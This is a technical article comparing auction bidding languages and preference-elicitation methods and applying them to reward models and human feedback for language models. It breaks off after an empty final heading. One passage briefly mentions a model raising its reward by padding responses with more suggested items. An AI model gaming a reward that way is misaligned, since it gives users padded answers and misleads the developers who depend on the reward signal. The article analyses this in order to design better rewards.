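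### Combining OR and XOR

Bidders can also nest the two operators. An OR-of-XOR bid is a set of XOR bids, any number of which can be accepted together. This form suits diminishing returns. Suppose the first copy of something is worth 5, the second 3 and the third 1. The bidder submits three XOR bids for any one copy, the first offering 5, the second 3 and the third 1. The total offer is 5 for one copy and 5 + 3 = 8 for two. This takes n² atomic bids for n copies.

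An XOR-of-OR bid combines several OR bids, only one of which can be accepted. Nisan's example is a buyer who wants items of a single colour. Half the items are red and half are blue, and a combination is worth the number of reds or the number of blues, whichever is larger. The bid "(OR of all the reds) XOR (OR of all the blues)" expresses these values with one atomic bid per item.

An OR-of-XOR bid for the same buyer is far longer. If a red bid and a blue bid were in different XOR bids, the OR would add their values, making a mixed combination worth too much. All the atomic bids must therefore be in a single XOR bid, which needs a separate entry for every set of reds and every set of blues. For other buyers, OR-of-XOR can be the shorter language. If each item is worth 1 up to a limit of K items, OR-of-XOR needs at most n² atomic bids, while Nisan proves that XOR-of-OR can need exponentially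 many.

The OR* language is at least as brief as either. It adds dummy items, worthless items that only make bids exclude each other. The shirt buyer can write "(red shirt and d: 10) OR (blue shirt and d: 10)". There is only one d, so the buyer gets only one shirt. Any nesting of OR and XOR with s atomic bids can be rewritten as an OR* bid with s atomic bids and fewer than s² dummy items. Nisan suggests hiding the dummy items behind an interface in which bidders mark which of their bids exclude each other.

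Even OR* is impractical when a combination is worth 1 if it contains at least half the items and 0 otherwise. Endriss (2008) gives a short version of Nisan's proof in the lecture slides *Computational Social Choice*. No atomic bid can name fewer than half the items, because it would give a positive value to a combination that should be worth 0. Every combination of exactly half the items therefore needs its own bid.

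| Valuation of 20 items | Short statement | Long statement |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | OR: 20 atomic bids | XOR: 1,048,575 |
| Items of one colour | XOR-of-OR: 20 | OR-of-XOR: 2,046 |
| At least half the items | (none among these languages) | OR*: 184,756 |

### Items that count more than once

In all these languages, an item can contribute to only one of the atomic bids that the bidder accepts together. This works for raw materials but not for a machine that can process several of them. *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions* (Boutilier and Hoos, 2001) gives the example of a buyer for whom four materials are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but only with the machine. An OR* bid can use the machine only once, so it needs a separate atomic bid for each of the 15 possible sets of materials.

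Boutilier and Hoos instead let bidders write logical formulas and attach a price to any part of a formula. An item makes every mention of it true, so four terms of the form "machine and material" are enough. The value of a formula follows three rules:

- "X and Y" with price p is worth the values of X and Y, plus p if both are satisfied.
- "X or Y" with price p is worth the values of X and Y, plus p if at least one is satisfied.
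- "X xor Y" is worth the larger of the two values.

Suppose a shipment worth 50 fits into two standard containers a and b, or into one large container c, whose convenience is worth another 5. The bid is ((a and b) or (c: 5)): 50. The two standard containers together are worth 50, the large one is worth 55, and all three are also worth 55. Boutilier and Hoos show that this language can express any valuation, and that its bids are never longer than the equivalent bids in OR, XOR or OR*.

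A polynomial is a simpler notation that also lets items count more than once. Each item is a variable that equals 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is absent. For the machine, the polynomial is

mr₁ + 2mr₂ + 3mr₃ + 4mr₄

Zinkevich and colleagues call this notation Toolbox DNF when all the coefficients are positive. Each term represents a task, its variables are the tools the task requires, and its coefficient is the task's value. One of their examples is a company that needs particular sets of patents to produce different medicines.

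With only positive coefficients, adding items can never lower another item's marginal value, so Toolbox DNF cannot express substitutes. Negative coefficients remove this limit. For the buyer who would pay 60 for either of two pairs of shoes and 70 for both, the polynomial is 60a + 60b − 50ab. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, give the general formula for the coefficients, known as the Möbius transform, under which every valuation has exactly one polynomial. The coefficient of a pair is the interaction I from the four-version test, measured with everything else absent. The recipe ratings, for example, become

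1 + 2q + 3s + 3qs

where q stands for quantities and s for steps, and the last coefficient is the interaction of 3 found earlier.

### Trees of SUM, MAX and ALL

Zinkevich and colleagues also describe values with trees, in which each item appears once and gates combine the results. A SUM gate adds its inputs, and a MAX gate takes the largest. An ALL gate adds its inputs but gives 0 if any of them is 0. The trip becomes

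ALL(MAX(10A, 9B), MAX(H₁, H₂, H₃))

One evaluates a tree from the items up to the root. A MAX gate at the root can return the higher of two destinations' values, so a tree can also represent the preferences of a traveller who needs a flight and a hotel in the same city, either Rome or Oslo.

Three more gates are for cases where the number of items matters. MAX₃ adds only the three highest inputs, which suits a holidaymaker who doesn't want to go out on more than three nights. ATLEAST₃ gives 0 unless at least three inputs are positive, which suits a holidaymaker who would rather stay at home than go out on fewer than three nights. The third gate combines a minimum with a maximum. For example, it can require at least ten positive inputs and add only the ten highest. If there are 20 items worth 0.1 each, this one gate gives 1 for any ten or more items and 0 otherwise, replacing 184,756 atomic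 bids.

A known tree also makes it easy to choose what to buy. Suppose flight A costs 8, flight B costs 4 and each hotel costs 2. After costs, the gain is 2 for flight A and 5 for flight B. A hotel is worth only 1, so buying none would be best if hotels were considered alone, but the ALL gate requires one. The algorithm therefore keeps two answers at each gate, the best choice overall and the best choice with a positive value before costs. It ends with flight B and a hotel, for a gain of 4. This is fast for a single buyer, but when items are divided between two people with such trees, even guaranteeing more than half of the best total value is NP-hard.

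### Overlapping groups of features

The notations so far treat an item as present or absent. Generalized additive utility, which Fishburn (1967) introduced in *Interdependence and Additivity in Multivariate, Unidimensional Expected Utility Theory*, also works for features with several grades. It divides the features into small groups, which may overlap, gives each group a score that can depend on its members in any way, and adds the group scores:

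u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃)

Grabisch and Labreuche give an example with marks in mathematics, physics and languages. Among students with 40 in mathematics, an examiner prefers one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages. Among students with 80 in mathematics, the preference is reversed, because strength in one science makes the other less important. Adding a joint score for mathematics and physics to a score for languages can produce this reversal, but adding separate scores for the three subjects cannot, since the mathematics mark is the same on both sides of each comparison.

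Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, state that a given set of groups is enough exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities within every group. For two features, this is the earlier test with coin flips. If being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0, the person prefers a coin flip between both and neither to one between health alone and wealth alone. The two features must therefore be in one group.

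Bacchus and Grove find groups by drawing a graph that links two features if the person cares whether they occur together when all other features are fixed. A set of features becomes a group if all of them are linked to one another and no other feature is linked to all of them. This method can make groups larger than necessary. If three features with ten grades each interact only in pairs, and every pair interacts, the method puts all three in one group with 1,000 values, although three tables of 100 values, one for each pair, would be enough.

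The saving can still be large. If 20 yes-or-no criteria fall into five groups of four, a developer needs 5 × 16 = 80 values instead of more than a million.

The scores of overlapping groups are hard to interpret, because points that belong to a shared feature can move from one group to another without changing any total. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, show that a group that scores two options 10 and 5 can just as well score them 5 and 10, if another group makes up the difference. A developer should therefore not treat a group's score as a measure of its importance. One remedy is to fix a default for every feature, value each group with all other features at their defaults, and subtract what the groups share. For the three features above, this gives

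u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u(x₁, x₂, default) + u(default, x₂, x₃) − u(default, x₂, default)

Grabisch and Labreuche offer another remedy when groups have at most two features. If a better grade never lowers the total, one can always choose the group scores so that a better grade never lowers any of them. This also reduces the number of conditions to check from exponential to quadratic in the number of features.

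### The trip in five languages

The trip shows how much the length of a statement depends on the language. Under XOR, the traveller lists the six pairs of a flight and a hotel, at 11 for flight A and 10 for flight B. No nesting of OR and XOR can do better, and neither can OR*. Each pair has value but its two items have none separately, so each pair needs its own atomic bid. As a logical bid, the trip is

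(A and (H₁ or H₂ or H₃): 11) xor (B and (H₁ or H₂ or H₃): 10)

The polynomial is (11A + 10B − 10AB) multiplied by

H₁ + H₂ + H₃ − H₁H₂ − H₁H₃ − H₂H₃ + H₁H₂H₃

This has 3 × 7 = 21 terms when multiplied out. Small groups don't help, because one term contains all five items, so they must form a single group.

| Language | Two flights, three hotels | Ten flights, ten hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5 items | 20 items |
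| XOR | 6 atomic bids | 100 atomic bids |
| Logical bid | 8 mentions of items | 110 mentions of items |
| Polynomial | 21 terms | 1,046,529 terms |
| Overlapping groups | 32 values | 1,048,576 values |

The last column assumes that every flight has a different value and that the hotels are still interchangeable. The tree is shortest because its gates match the way the traveller values trips. The tree's individual numbers still have no meaning on their own, because raising every hotel's value to 1.5 and lowering the flights' values to 9.5 and 8.5 would leave every trip's value unchanged.

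### Valuations without complements

If there are no complements, atomic bids on single items can express many valuations. Lehmann and colleagues arrange valuations without complements in five classes, each containing all the classes above it in the table.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| OR-of-XOR of single items | Several buyers who each want one item pool their purchases |
| Gross substitutes | Raising one item's price never reduces demand for another |
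| Submodular | An item's marginal value never rises as the combination grows |
| XOR-of-OR of single items | The highest of several additive valuations |
| No complements | The whole is never worth more than the sum of its parts |

The trip is outside this hierarchy, but for a traveller who already has a hotel, the two flights are in the first class.

Submodular valuations need not satisfy gross substitutes. Suppose three items are worth 2, 2 and 4, and a combination is worth the sum of its items up to a maximum of 4. At prices of 0, 1 and 2, the buyer takes the first two items and gains 3. If the price of the first rises to 2, the buyer takes only the third and no longer buys the second, although the second item's price has not changed. A rubric section with a cap on its points can behave the same way.

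Lehmann and colleagues also prove that for three or more items, gross-substitutes valuations have measure zero, so a valuation drawn at random from a continuous range almost never satisfies the condition. Submodular valuations have positive measure, and some remain submodular after any sufficiently small change. Noisy ratings will therefore almost never satisfy gross substitutes exactly, even if the underlying values do. This matters because economists rely on the condition to guarantee that prices for single items can lead buyers to an optimal allocation.

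A valuation's place in the hierarchy does not guarantee that the valuation can be stated briefly. Lehmann and colleagues show that any submodular valuation can be written as the maximum of several additive valuations, but their construction uses one additive valuation for each ordering of the items. Five items require 120 of them, and 20 items require more than two quintillion.

### Matching the language to the feedback

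These papers are about auctions and decisions, so applying their notations to feedback on language models is an inference. The items would be features of a response, such as the criteria it meets, and the stated value would be the reward.

| Relation between criteria | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All needed together | ALL(a, b, c) | Steps of a proof |
| Any one is enough | MAX(a, b) | Two wordings of the same warning |
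| Only the first few count | MAX₃(a, b, c, d, …) | Suggestions for a weekend |
| One makes others count | 5a + 2ab + ac | The right dose, evidence for it and when to take it |
| One consistent approach | MAX(SUM(a, b), SUM(c, d)) | Notes that follow one of two layouts |
| Mild interactions | Small overlapping groups | Quantities and steps in a recipe |

ALL is the rule behind the conjunctive groups in ProRubric, whereas MAX removes the reward for saying the same thing twice. When points overlap only partly, a developer could borrow another of Lehmann and colleagues' examples, in which a set of radio licences is worth the total population it covers, counting each person once. A set of points would then be worth the total weight of the user's questions it answers, and valuations of this kind are always submodular.

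MAX₃ might also have helped in the medical experiment, where a model could raise its reward by naming more items. After three good suggestions, another would add to the reward only if it was better than one of those three. But the model could still gain by padding the response to meet other criteria.

Trees are a poor fit for an essential criterion that has value by itself and also makes other criteria count. If the right dose is worth 5 alone and the evidence for it is worth nothing alone, no tree that uses each criterion once can express both facts. An ALL gate would make the dose worthless without the evidence, and a SUM or MAX gate would reward the evidence without the dose. The polynomial 5a + 2ab, where a is the dose and b is the evidence, can express both, and so can a logical bid. GEAR's reward is also a polynomial of this kind when the judge's verdicts are yes or no. A criterion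 of weight w that keeps 20% of its score when its condition fails contributes 0.2w when the criterion is met and another 0.8w when the condition is met too. GEAR cannot represent substitutes because all the coefficients are positive.

OR* is usually less suitable for feedback than these notations, because a criterion that has been met can count toward several combinations. A correct diagnosis can support the choice of treatment, the warning signs and the follow-up advice at once, just as the machine can process several materials.

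Most bidding languages also assume that an extra item never hurts. Endriss gives the bid "({a}: 7) XOR ({a, b}: 5)", in which a and b together are worth 7, not 5, because the bidder could throw b away. This assumption fails when a response recommends a needless high-risk test, because the reader can't throw the test away. The developer can handle such a fault by making its absence the criterion, as in "recommends no needless tests". That doesn't work for a feature that improves some answers and spoils others, as chocolate sauce improves ice cream and spoils fish. For such a feature, the developer needs a polynomial with negative coefficients or a group that contains both the feature and whatever its value depends on.

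An expert who writes a rubric could probably mark which criteria depend on each other and which are redundant, much as the bidders in Nisan's work would mark bids that exclude each other. Supplying the numbers is harder. Zinkevich and colleagues doubt that people can state a formula that fully captures their preferences, and prefer to work it out from answers to simpler questions about what particular combinations are worth.

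## Choosing which questions to ask

When someone works out a person's tree or polynomial from answers to simple questions, some kinds of answer rule out far more possibilities than others. The number of questions needed therefore depends largely on which ones are asked.

### What one answer reveals

The trip has five items and therefore 32 combinations, counting the empty one. Here are four questions one could ask the traveller.

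| Question | Example | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Value query | What are flight B and a hotel worth to you? | One exact value |
| Comparison | With a hotel included, do you prefer flight A or flight B? | One inequality |
| Choice from a menu of k | Which of these k packages is best? | k − 1 inequalities |
| Demand query | At these prices, what would you buy? | 31 inequalities |

At the prices used earlier (8 for flight A, 4 for flight B and 2 for each hotel), the traveller buys flight B and a hotel and gains 4. This choice shows that the trip with flight B is worth at least 6 and that the trip with flight A is worth at most 4 more. It also compares the chosen trip with the other 29 combinations. A demand query is in effect a choice from a menu that lists every combination with its price. But it gives no exact values, and the traveller has to find the best purchase, which with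 20 items means choosing among more than a million combinations.

Blumrosen and Nisan show in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* that a moderate number of demand queries can replace a value query. To find out what a hotel adds to flight A, one can make flight A free, price the hotel at 8 and price everything else too high to buy. If the traveller takes the hotel, it adds at least 8, and the next query can price it at 12. Halving the range each time finds any whole number from 0 to 15 in four queries. The value of a combination is the sum of what each item adds to the ones before it, so five items take at most 20 demand queries.

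Replacing a demand query with value queries can be impractical. In Blumrosen and Nisan's example, each item is worth 2 to a buyer, and one hidden combination of exactly half the items is worth an extra 2. With 20 items priced at 2.10 each, the hidden combination gives a gain of 2 − 10 × 0.10 = 1 and any other purchase loses money, so one demand query reveals it. Someone using value queries might have to ask about nearly all 184,756 combinations of ten items to find it.

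### Learning a tree from value queries

Value queries work much better when the valuation has a simple structure. Zinkevich and colleagues show how to learn any tree of SUM, MAX and ALL gates with a number of value queries proportional to n².

If there are no ALL gates, it is enough to ask for the value of every item and every pair, which takes 210 questions for 20 items. Two items that meet at a SUM gate are worth the sum of their separate values, and two that meet at a MAX gate are worth the larger one. One then draws a graph that links each pair meeting at a MAX gate. If the graph has separate pieces, the top gate is a SUM and each piece is one of its branches. If the graph is connected, the top gate is a MAX, and its branches are the separate pieces of a second graph that links only the pairs meeting at a SUM gate. The same procedure then works inside each branch.

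This fails for the trip, because any single item, pair of flights or pair of hotels is worth 0. The full method handles ALL gates in three steps.

1. **Find out what is necessary.** Treat any value above 0 as "yes" and 0 as "no". SUM and MAX gates then behave like OR, and ALL gates behave like AND. A method from Angluin, Hellerstein and Karpinski, in *Learning Read-Once Formulas with Queries*, recovers this simpler tree.
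2. **Separate SUM from MAX.** For each pair of branches under an OR, check whether having both is worth more than having the better one. Any ALL gate above them must be satisfied during the check, so the combination has to include working items from its other branches.
3. **Find values for the items** that reproduce the answers.

A simple version of the first step is enough for the trip. It starts with every item, removes items as long as the value stays above 0, then tries each removed item in place of the ones that remain.

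| Combination | Value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, H₁, H₂, H₃ | 11 | Some trip is possible |
| B, H₁, H₂, H₃ | 10 | Discard A |
| H₁, H₂, H₃ | 0 | Keep B |
| B, H₂, H₃ | 10 | Discard H₁ |
| B, H₃ | 10 | Discard H₂ |
| B | 0 | Keep H₃ |
| A, H₃ | 11 | A can replace B |
| A | 0 | A is not enough alone |
| H₁, H₃ | 0 | H₁ cannot replace B |
| B, H₁ | 10 | H₁ can replace H₃ |
| H₂, H₃ | 0 | H₂ cannot replace B |
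| B, H₂ | 10 | H₂ can replace H₃ |
| A, B, H₃ | 11 | The flights meet at a MAX gate |
| B, H₁, H₂ | 10 | H₁ and H₂ meet at a MAX gate |
| B, H₁, H₃ | 10 | H₁ and H₃ meet at a MAX gate |

Each item appears only once in the tree, so after 12 questions the only possibility left is "(A or B) and (H₁ or H₂ or H₃)". The answers to the last three questions, with an earlier answer for H₂ and H₃, show that both ORs are MAX gates. Setting the values takes no further questions. Flight A must be worth 1 more than flight B, the hotels must be equal, and flight B and a hotel must total 10. Any positive split of the 10 fits the answers. If a SUM gate had joined the hotels, adding a second hotel would have revealed its value and fixed the split.

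Asking 15 questions instead of 31 saves only about half the questions here, but the saving grows quickly with the number of items. For 20 items, the second step takes fewer than 760 questions and the third at most 60.

The method assumes exact answers from someone whose values form such a tree. Zinkevich and colleagues give a version that tolerates inexact answers for trees without ALL gates. If every answer is within δ of the value the true tree gives, this version's error on a combination of s items is below 6δs + δ. On a ten-point scale with δ = 0.5, that allows an error of up to 9.5 points for three items, so the guarantee is of little use for ratings. ALL gates are even more sensitive to inexact answers, because the first step depends on telling a worthless combination from a slightly useful one.

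Polynomials with positive coefficients need no tree, and Zinkevich and colleagues learn them one term at a time. Take the earlier example 5a + 2ab + ac, where a is the right dose, b the evidence for it and c when to take it. Removing items from the full set while its value stays above 0 leaves a alone, worth 5. Subtracting 5a from all the values and repeating the process gives 2ab and then ac, after which every remaining value is 0. The number of questions is at most roughly the number of items times the number of terms, so the method suits a rubric with a few essential criteria.

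### Asking only what the decision needs

Finding the best allocation often doesn't require learning the whole valuation. Blum and colleagues give the example of a collector who would pay 100 for a complete set and at most 50 for anything less. If the only other bidder would pay at most 50 even for the whole set, the collector should get everything, whatever the smaller combinations are worth.

They credit Noam Nisan with a more general shortcut for two bidders. If one bidder's values are additive, n value queries to that bidder and one demand query to the other are enough. Suppose the additive bidder values flight A at 8, flight B at 4 and each hotel at 2, a total of 18. If the traveller gets combination S, the additive bidder gets the rest, and the total value is

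v(S) + 18 − (the additive bidder's value for S)

The best division therefore maximises the traveller's value minus the other bidder's value for the same items. The traveller can identify it by answering a demand query that uses the other bidder's values as prices. The traveller answers "flight B and a hotel", which solves the problem in six questions, compared with 15 for learning the tree. The shortcut works however complicated the traveller's preferences are.

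If neither side is additive, Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, show how to convert a large family of learning algorithms into methods for auctions. These algorithms use value queries and a second question, "Is this your complete valuation, and if not, where is it wrong?" No bidder could be expected to answer that, so Lahaie and Parkes replace it with a question about a purchase:

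1. Run a separate learning algorithm for each bidder until every one either needs an answer to the second question or has finished.
2. Treat the current guesses as true. Work out the best division of the items, and prices at which each bidder should be content with their share.
3. Show each bidder their share and the prices, and ask whether they would prefer another combination.
4. If everyone is content, stop. If someone prefers another combination, ask for the values of both combinations, correct the guess and continue.

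The last step always finds an error, because the bidder disagrees with a guess that the proposed share was at least as good as any other combination at those prices. The guessed value of at least one of the two combinations must therefore be wrong. If everyone is content, the division is optimal even if the guesses are still wrong about combinations that don't affect it.

The number of questions depends on the language in which the algorithm writes its guesses. Learning an XOR bid with t atomic bids takes at most t + 1 rounds of the second question and t × n value queries. The trip needs six atomic bids, so it takes at most seven rounds and 30 value queries. The tree method needs fewer questions because its language fits the trip better.

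Lahaie and Parkes's method requires separate prices for combinations. Blum and colleagues prove that with prices only for single items, learning some valuations of this kind takes exponentially many questions. But prices for combinations can take a long time to state. Blumrosen and Nisan point out that in the XOR language, even a price of 1 per item requires a separate entry for every combination.

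### Menus that contain near-duplicates

People who give feedback on language models usually compare two responses. Larger menus seem like an easy way to learn more from each answer, but the standard model of choice can then reward the less popular kind of response. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, trace the problem to an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between the chances of choosing two options never depends on what else is on the menu. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger menus makes this assumption:

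P(option i chosen) = e^(rᵢ) / (sum of e^r over the menu)

Suppose half of a population prefers dogs to cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get 50% when a menu offers both. If someone adds "feline", the model scores all three options equally and predicts a third for each, although dog lovers have no reason to change their minds. The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960, as *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) recounts.

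When a model that makes this assumption is trained on real choices, it can only fit the split vote by adjusting the scores. In Xu and colleagues' example, 60% of people prefer concise answers and 40% prefer verbose ones, and nobody cares which concise answer they get. If a menu has two concise answers and one verbose answer, each concise answer gets 30% of the choices and the verbose answer gets 40%. The fitted model therefore scores the verbose answer ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than either concise answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to be verbose, against the majority's wishes. With one answer of each kind, the concise answer would correctly have scored ln(3/2), or about 0.41, higher.

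Xu and colleagues also show how large a majority must be to survive this effect. If a share q of the candidate answers is concise and each menu has k answers, the share of people who prefer concise answers has to exceed

(q − qᵏ) / (1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ)

This is the average share of concise answers in menus that contain both kinds. With q = 80%, it gives the following thresholds.

| Answers in the menu | Majority needed |
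|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 8 | 76% |

A language model that already writes mostly concise answers makes the problem worse, because people's choices are divided among its many concise answers. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, fails in the same way.

Xu and colleagues suggest splitting each choice from a menu into several pairwise comparisons, but warn that this may have other flaws. In their example, splitting doesn't help if the chosen answer is counted as beating each of the others. For every 100 people, the 60 who choose a concise answer produce 60 wins over the verbose one, but the 40 who choose the verbose answer produce 80 wins over the two concise ones, so the verbose answer still comes out ahead by ln(4/3). A full ranking of the three answers would solve this, because the 60 people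 would then each record two wins over the verbose answer.

Some methods have trouble with duplicates even when people only compare pairs. One alternative to standard training is meant to match the mix of preferences in the population, so if 60% of people prefer concise answers, it should produce them 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues show that with 10 interchangeable concise answers and 100 interchangeable verbose ones, it produces concise answers only 13% of the time (15/115). They expect such training to favour long answers, because there are many more ways to write a thousand words than ten.

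Standard reward models trained on pairwise comparisons have a milder version of the problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, note that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many people's comparisons ranks responses as a Borda count does, by their average win rate when every pair appears equally often. Suppose response P beats Q 60% of the time and R 75% of the time, while Q beats R 90% of the time. P's average is 67.5% and Q's is 65%. Adding a copy of R raises P's average to 70% and Q's to 73%, so Q overtakes P although nobody's opinion has changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that a reweighted version of the training loss is robust to near-duplicates, provided preferences change gradually between similar responses.

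Removing duplicates doesn't make every menu neutral. People are also more likely to choose an option when the menu includes an inferior version of it. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes this effect and reports a test of an AI decision service, in which asking one yes-or-no question per option made the answers independent of the menu but somewhat less accurate.

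### What best-of-three choices add

The split vote that misleads a standard reward model is also informative, because if two answers take votes from each other but not from a third, the same people probably like both. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model without the independence assumption can learn such correlations from choices among three options, but not from comparisons of two.

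In one model, each response has a value that varies from person to person according to a normal distribution, and the values of different responses can be correlated. If three responses have the same average value, each wins half of its pairwise comparisons whatever the correlations are, so no amount of pairwise data can show whether two of the responses appeal to the same people.

Choices among all three do depend on the correlations. If the values have equal variance and only the first two responses are correlated, with correlation ρ, a standard formula for normal distributions gives

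P(third response chosen) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π

| Correlation between the first two | Third response chosen |
|---|---|
| −1 | 25% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 50% |

For the general case, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of each complete ranking of three responses determine all the averages and correlations, except for the scale's zero and unit. Researchers can calculate these probabilities from best-of-three choices and pairwise comparisons, so raters don't need to give full rankings.

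The practical gains so far are modest. The researchers gave each model one person's ranking of four items and used it to predict that person's preference between two others. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, the model trained on choices among three was right 79% of the time, while the same model trained on pairs did no better than chance. On a survey in which everyone ranked the same types of sushi, the model trained on choices among three was right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the model trained on pairs and 66% for a standard model that assumes independence. On film ratings, the model trained on choices among three was about as accurate as the standard one.

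Correlations matter more when a system chooses several options to offer. For the best two-item sushi menu, the standard model picked two kinds of tuna. The best-of-three model picked one kind of tuna, plus sea urchin, which many people love and many others dislike. More people found their favourite on this menu than on the all-tuna one.

### Choosing one option and using several together

The two kinds of tuna are substitutes for a diner who will order one dish, but we can infer little from the same correlation about options that a person uses together. In the Netflix data that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues analysed, people who liked *Spider-Man* also tended to like *Spider-Man 2*, with a correlation of 0.56. Offering both adds little for someone choosing one film for tonight, but someone with a free weekend may value the second film more after seeing the first, which would make the two films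 complements.

When each person takes one option from a menu, the menu's value is the average of the values people place on their favorite options. Adding an option helps only the people who prefer it to everything already there, and fewer people do as the menu grows. The valuation is therefore always submodular, so it can represent substitutes but never complements. This valuation fits a case where a user asks for five possible titles and will use one.

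A user who asks for a travel plan needs all its parts. Asking people to choose the best of a flight, a hotel and another flight will not show that the flight needs the hotel, however many people answer. The question can only show this if the options are combinations, such as a flight with a hotel, two flights, or a flight alone.

### How a rater differs from a bidder

Bidders state values in money, so one can subtract a price of 6 from a value of 10. A rater's score of 10 has no such unit, and comparisons don't even determine the spacing between scores. A demand query for raters therefore needs something other than money as the price.

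An auctioneer also publishes a list of items before the bidding starts. Responses to a prompt have no such list, so the developer has to decide which features count as items and which responses count as the same. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model can distinguish too few features or too many. If it distinguishes few, it treats responses as equal when people do not. If it distinguishes more, it also has to fit more disagreements between people, and no set of scores can fit some of these. For example, if two thirds of raters prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R and two thirds prefer R to P, then P would have to score higher than Q, Q higher than R, and R higher than P, which is impossible. On real preference data, an intermediate number of features often gave the best fit.

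Such cycles come from pooling different people's answers. Auctions avoid this by keeping each bidder's valuation separate, as Lahaie and Parkes do. A developer who wants to learn a tree in the same way should ask one rater the whole sequence of questions, since answers from several people may not fit any tree.

Bidders have a reason to lie, because a false bid may get them the same items for less. Auctioneers can remove this incentive by charging each bidder what the others lose because that bidder takes part, and Blum and colleagues rely on this when they assume truthful answers. Raters don't receive the response they choose, so they have little to gain from lying in this way. But they also lose nothing by answering carelessly, whereas a careless bidder may pay too much.

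### A budget question for raters

Length could replace prices, since every part of a reply takes up space and reading time. This is a proposal, not an established method. The developer would list possible parts of a reply with their lengths and ask, "Which parts would you include if the reply can have at most 100 words? Leave out anything that doesn't help."

Suppose a patient has asked about a medicine, and the rater's values are as follows.

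| Part | Words | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The right dose | 40 | 5 |
| Evidence for the dose | 60 | 2, but only with the dose |
| When to take it | 30 | 1, but only with the dose |
| How to store it | 30 | 1.5 |

The rater chooses the dose, when to take it and how to store it, for a total of 7.5. Twelve combinations fit within 100 words, counting the empty one, so the developer learns that this one is at least as good as the other 11. To test for complements, the developer can remove the dose from the list and ask again. The rater now keeps only the storage advice. The advice on when to take the medicine would still have fit, so the rater must have dropped it because it is useless without the dose.

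A version that is easier for the rater would borrow from Lahaie and Parkes. The developer shows the rater the response of up to 100 words that the reward model scores highest, and asks whether the rater can see a better use of the same 100 words. If so, the two versions form a comparison that the reward model gets wrong, which makes it especially useful for training.

A budget can show that the value of one part depends on another, but not how many points that dependence is worth. As with a comparison, the answer depends only on how the rater ranks the combinations. Measuring the points would require the rater to give up something for each extra word, such as minutes they could otherwise keep for themselves. Each minute would also have to be worth about the same to them.

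Lengths are also harder to vary than prices. An auctioneer can halve the price of a hotel without changing the hotel, but a developer who cuts the evidence from 60 words to 30 may make it less convincing. Changing the total budget or removing whole parts is therefore safer than rewriting the parts at different lengths.

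## Estimating how many questions are needed

Every question takes a rater's time, so a developer has to know roughly how many a method will require. Even for the same items, the number can range from a handful to hundreds of millions. It depends mostly on how many items interact at once and on whether the developer wants to learn a person's values or only to make a good choice.

### Counting interactions

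The number of questions stays manageable if only small groups of items interact. Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi (2005), in *Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations*, study valuations in which at most k items interact at once. In the polynomial notation, no term has more than k variables, so asking for the value of every combination of up to k items is enough to find all the coefficients. The value of a single item is its coefficient. The coefficient of a larger group, up to k items, is the group's value minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups and single items within it. Any combination of more than k items is worth the sum of the terms it contains.

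| Largest interaction | Questions for 20 items | Questions for 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 |
| Two items | 210 | 465 |
| Three items | 1,350 | 4,525 |
| Four items | 6,195 | 31,930 |
| No limit | 1,048,575 | 1,073,741,823 |

This method saves no questions for the trip, because the trip's polynomial has a term with all five items. It would require asking about all 31 combinations, while the tree method needed 15 questions. Even when few questions are needed, the final choice can be hard to compute. Conitzer and colleagues show that finding the best way to divide items among bidders is NP-hard even if items interact only in pairs.

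Most of the possible interactions probably don't exist, and a method that searches for the real ones can save far more. Suppose a valuation has only s terms, each with at most d items. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, find all of them with a number of value queries proportional to

s × d × log(n/d)

They also prove that no method can do much better. With 100 criteria, there are 166,750 combinations of up to three. If only ten of these matter, the formula gives about 150 (using base-2 logarithms), but the actual number of questions is some multiple of this.

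The method removes a group of items from the full set and queries the new value. The drop in value is the sum of all terms that contain at least one removed item. If the value doesn't change, the method rules out all of those terms at once. Otherwise, it keeps splitting until it has isolated each term.

This reasoning fails when coefficients cancel. The value of two interchangeable hotels is H₁ + H₂ − H₁H₂, so removing the second hotel from the full set does not change the value, and someone using the method would conclude that this hotel appears in no term. Erginbas and colleagues assume that such cancellation does not occur, which is always true when every coefficient is positive. The method therefore suits complements better than exact substitutes.

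They also offer a version that asks up to about d times as many questions but in far fewer rounds, and the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of terms. This would be useful for human feedback because a developer can send each round to raters as a batch.

A developer rarely knows in advance whether someone's values form a tree or contain only small interactions. *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (2004) shows that if two classes of valuations are each easy to learn, so is their union. To learn the union, a developer can run both methods and compare the two valuations they produce. If these differ, asking about one combination on which they disagree rules out at least one of them.

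### No limit on interactions

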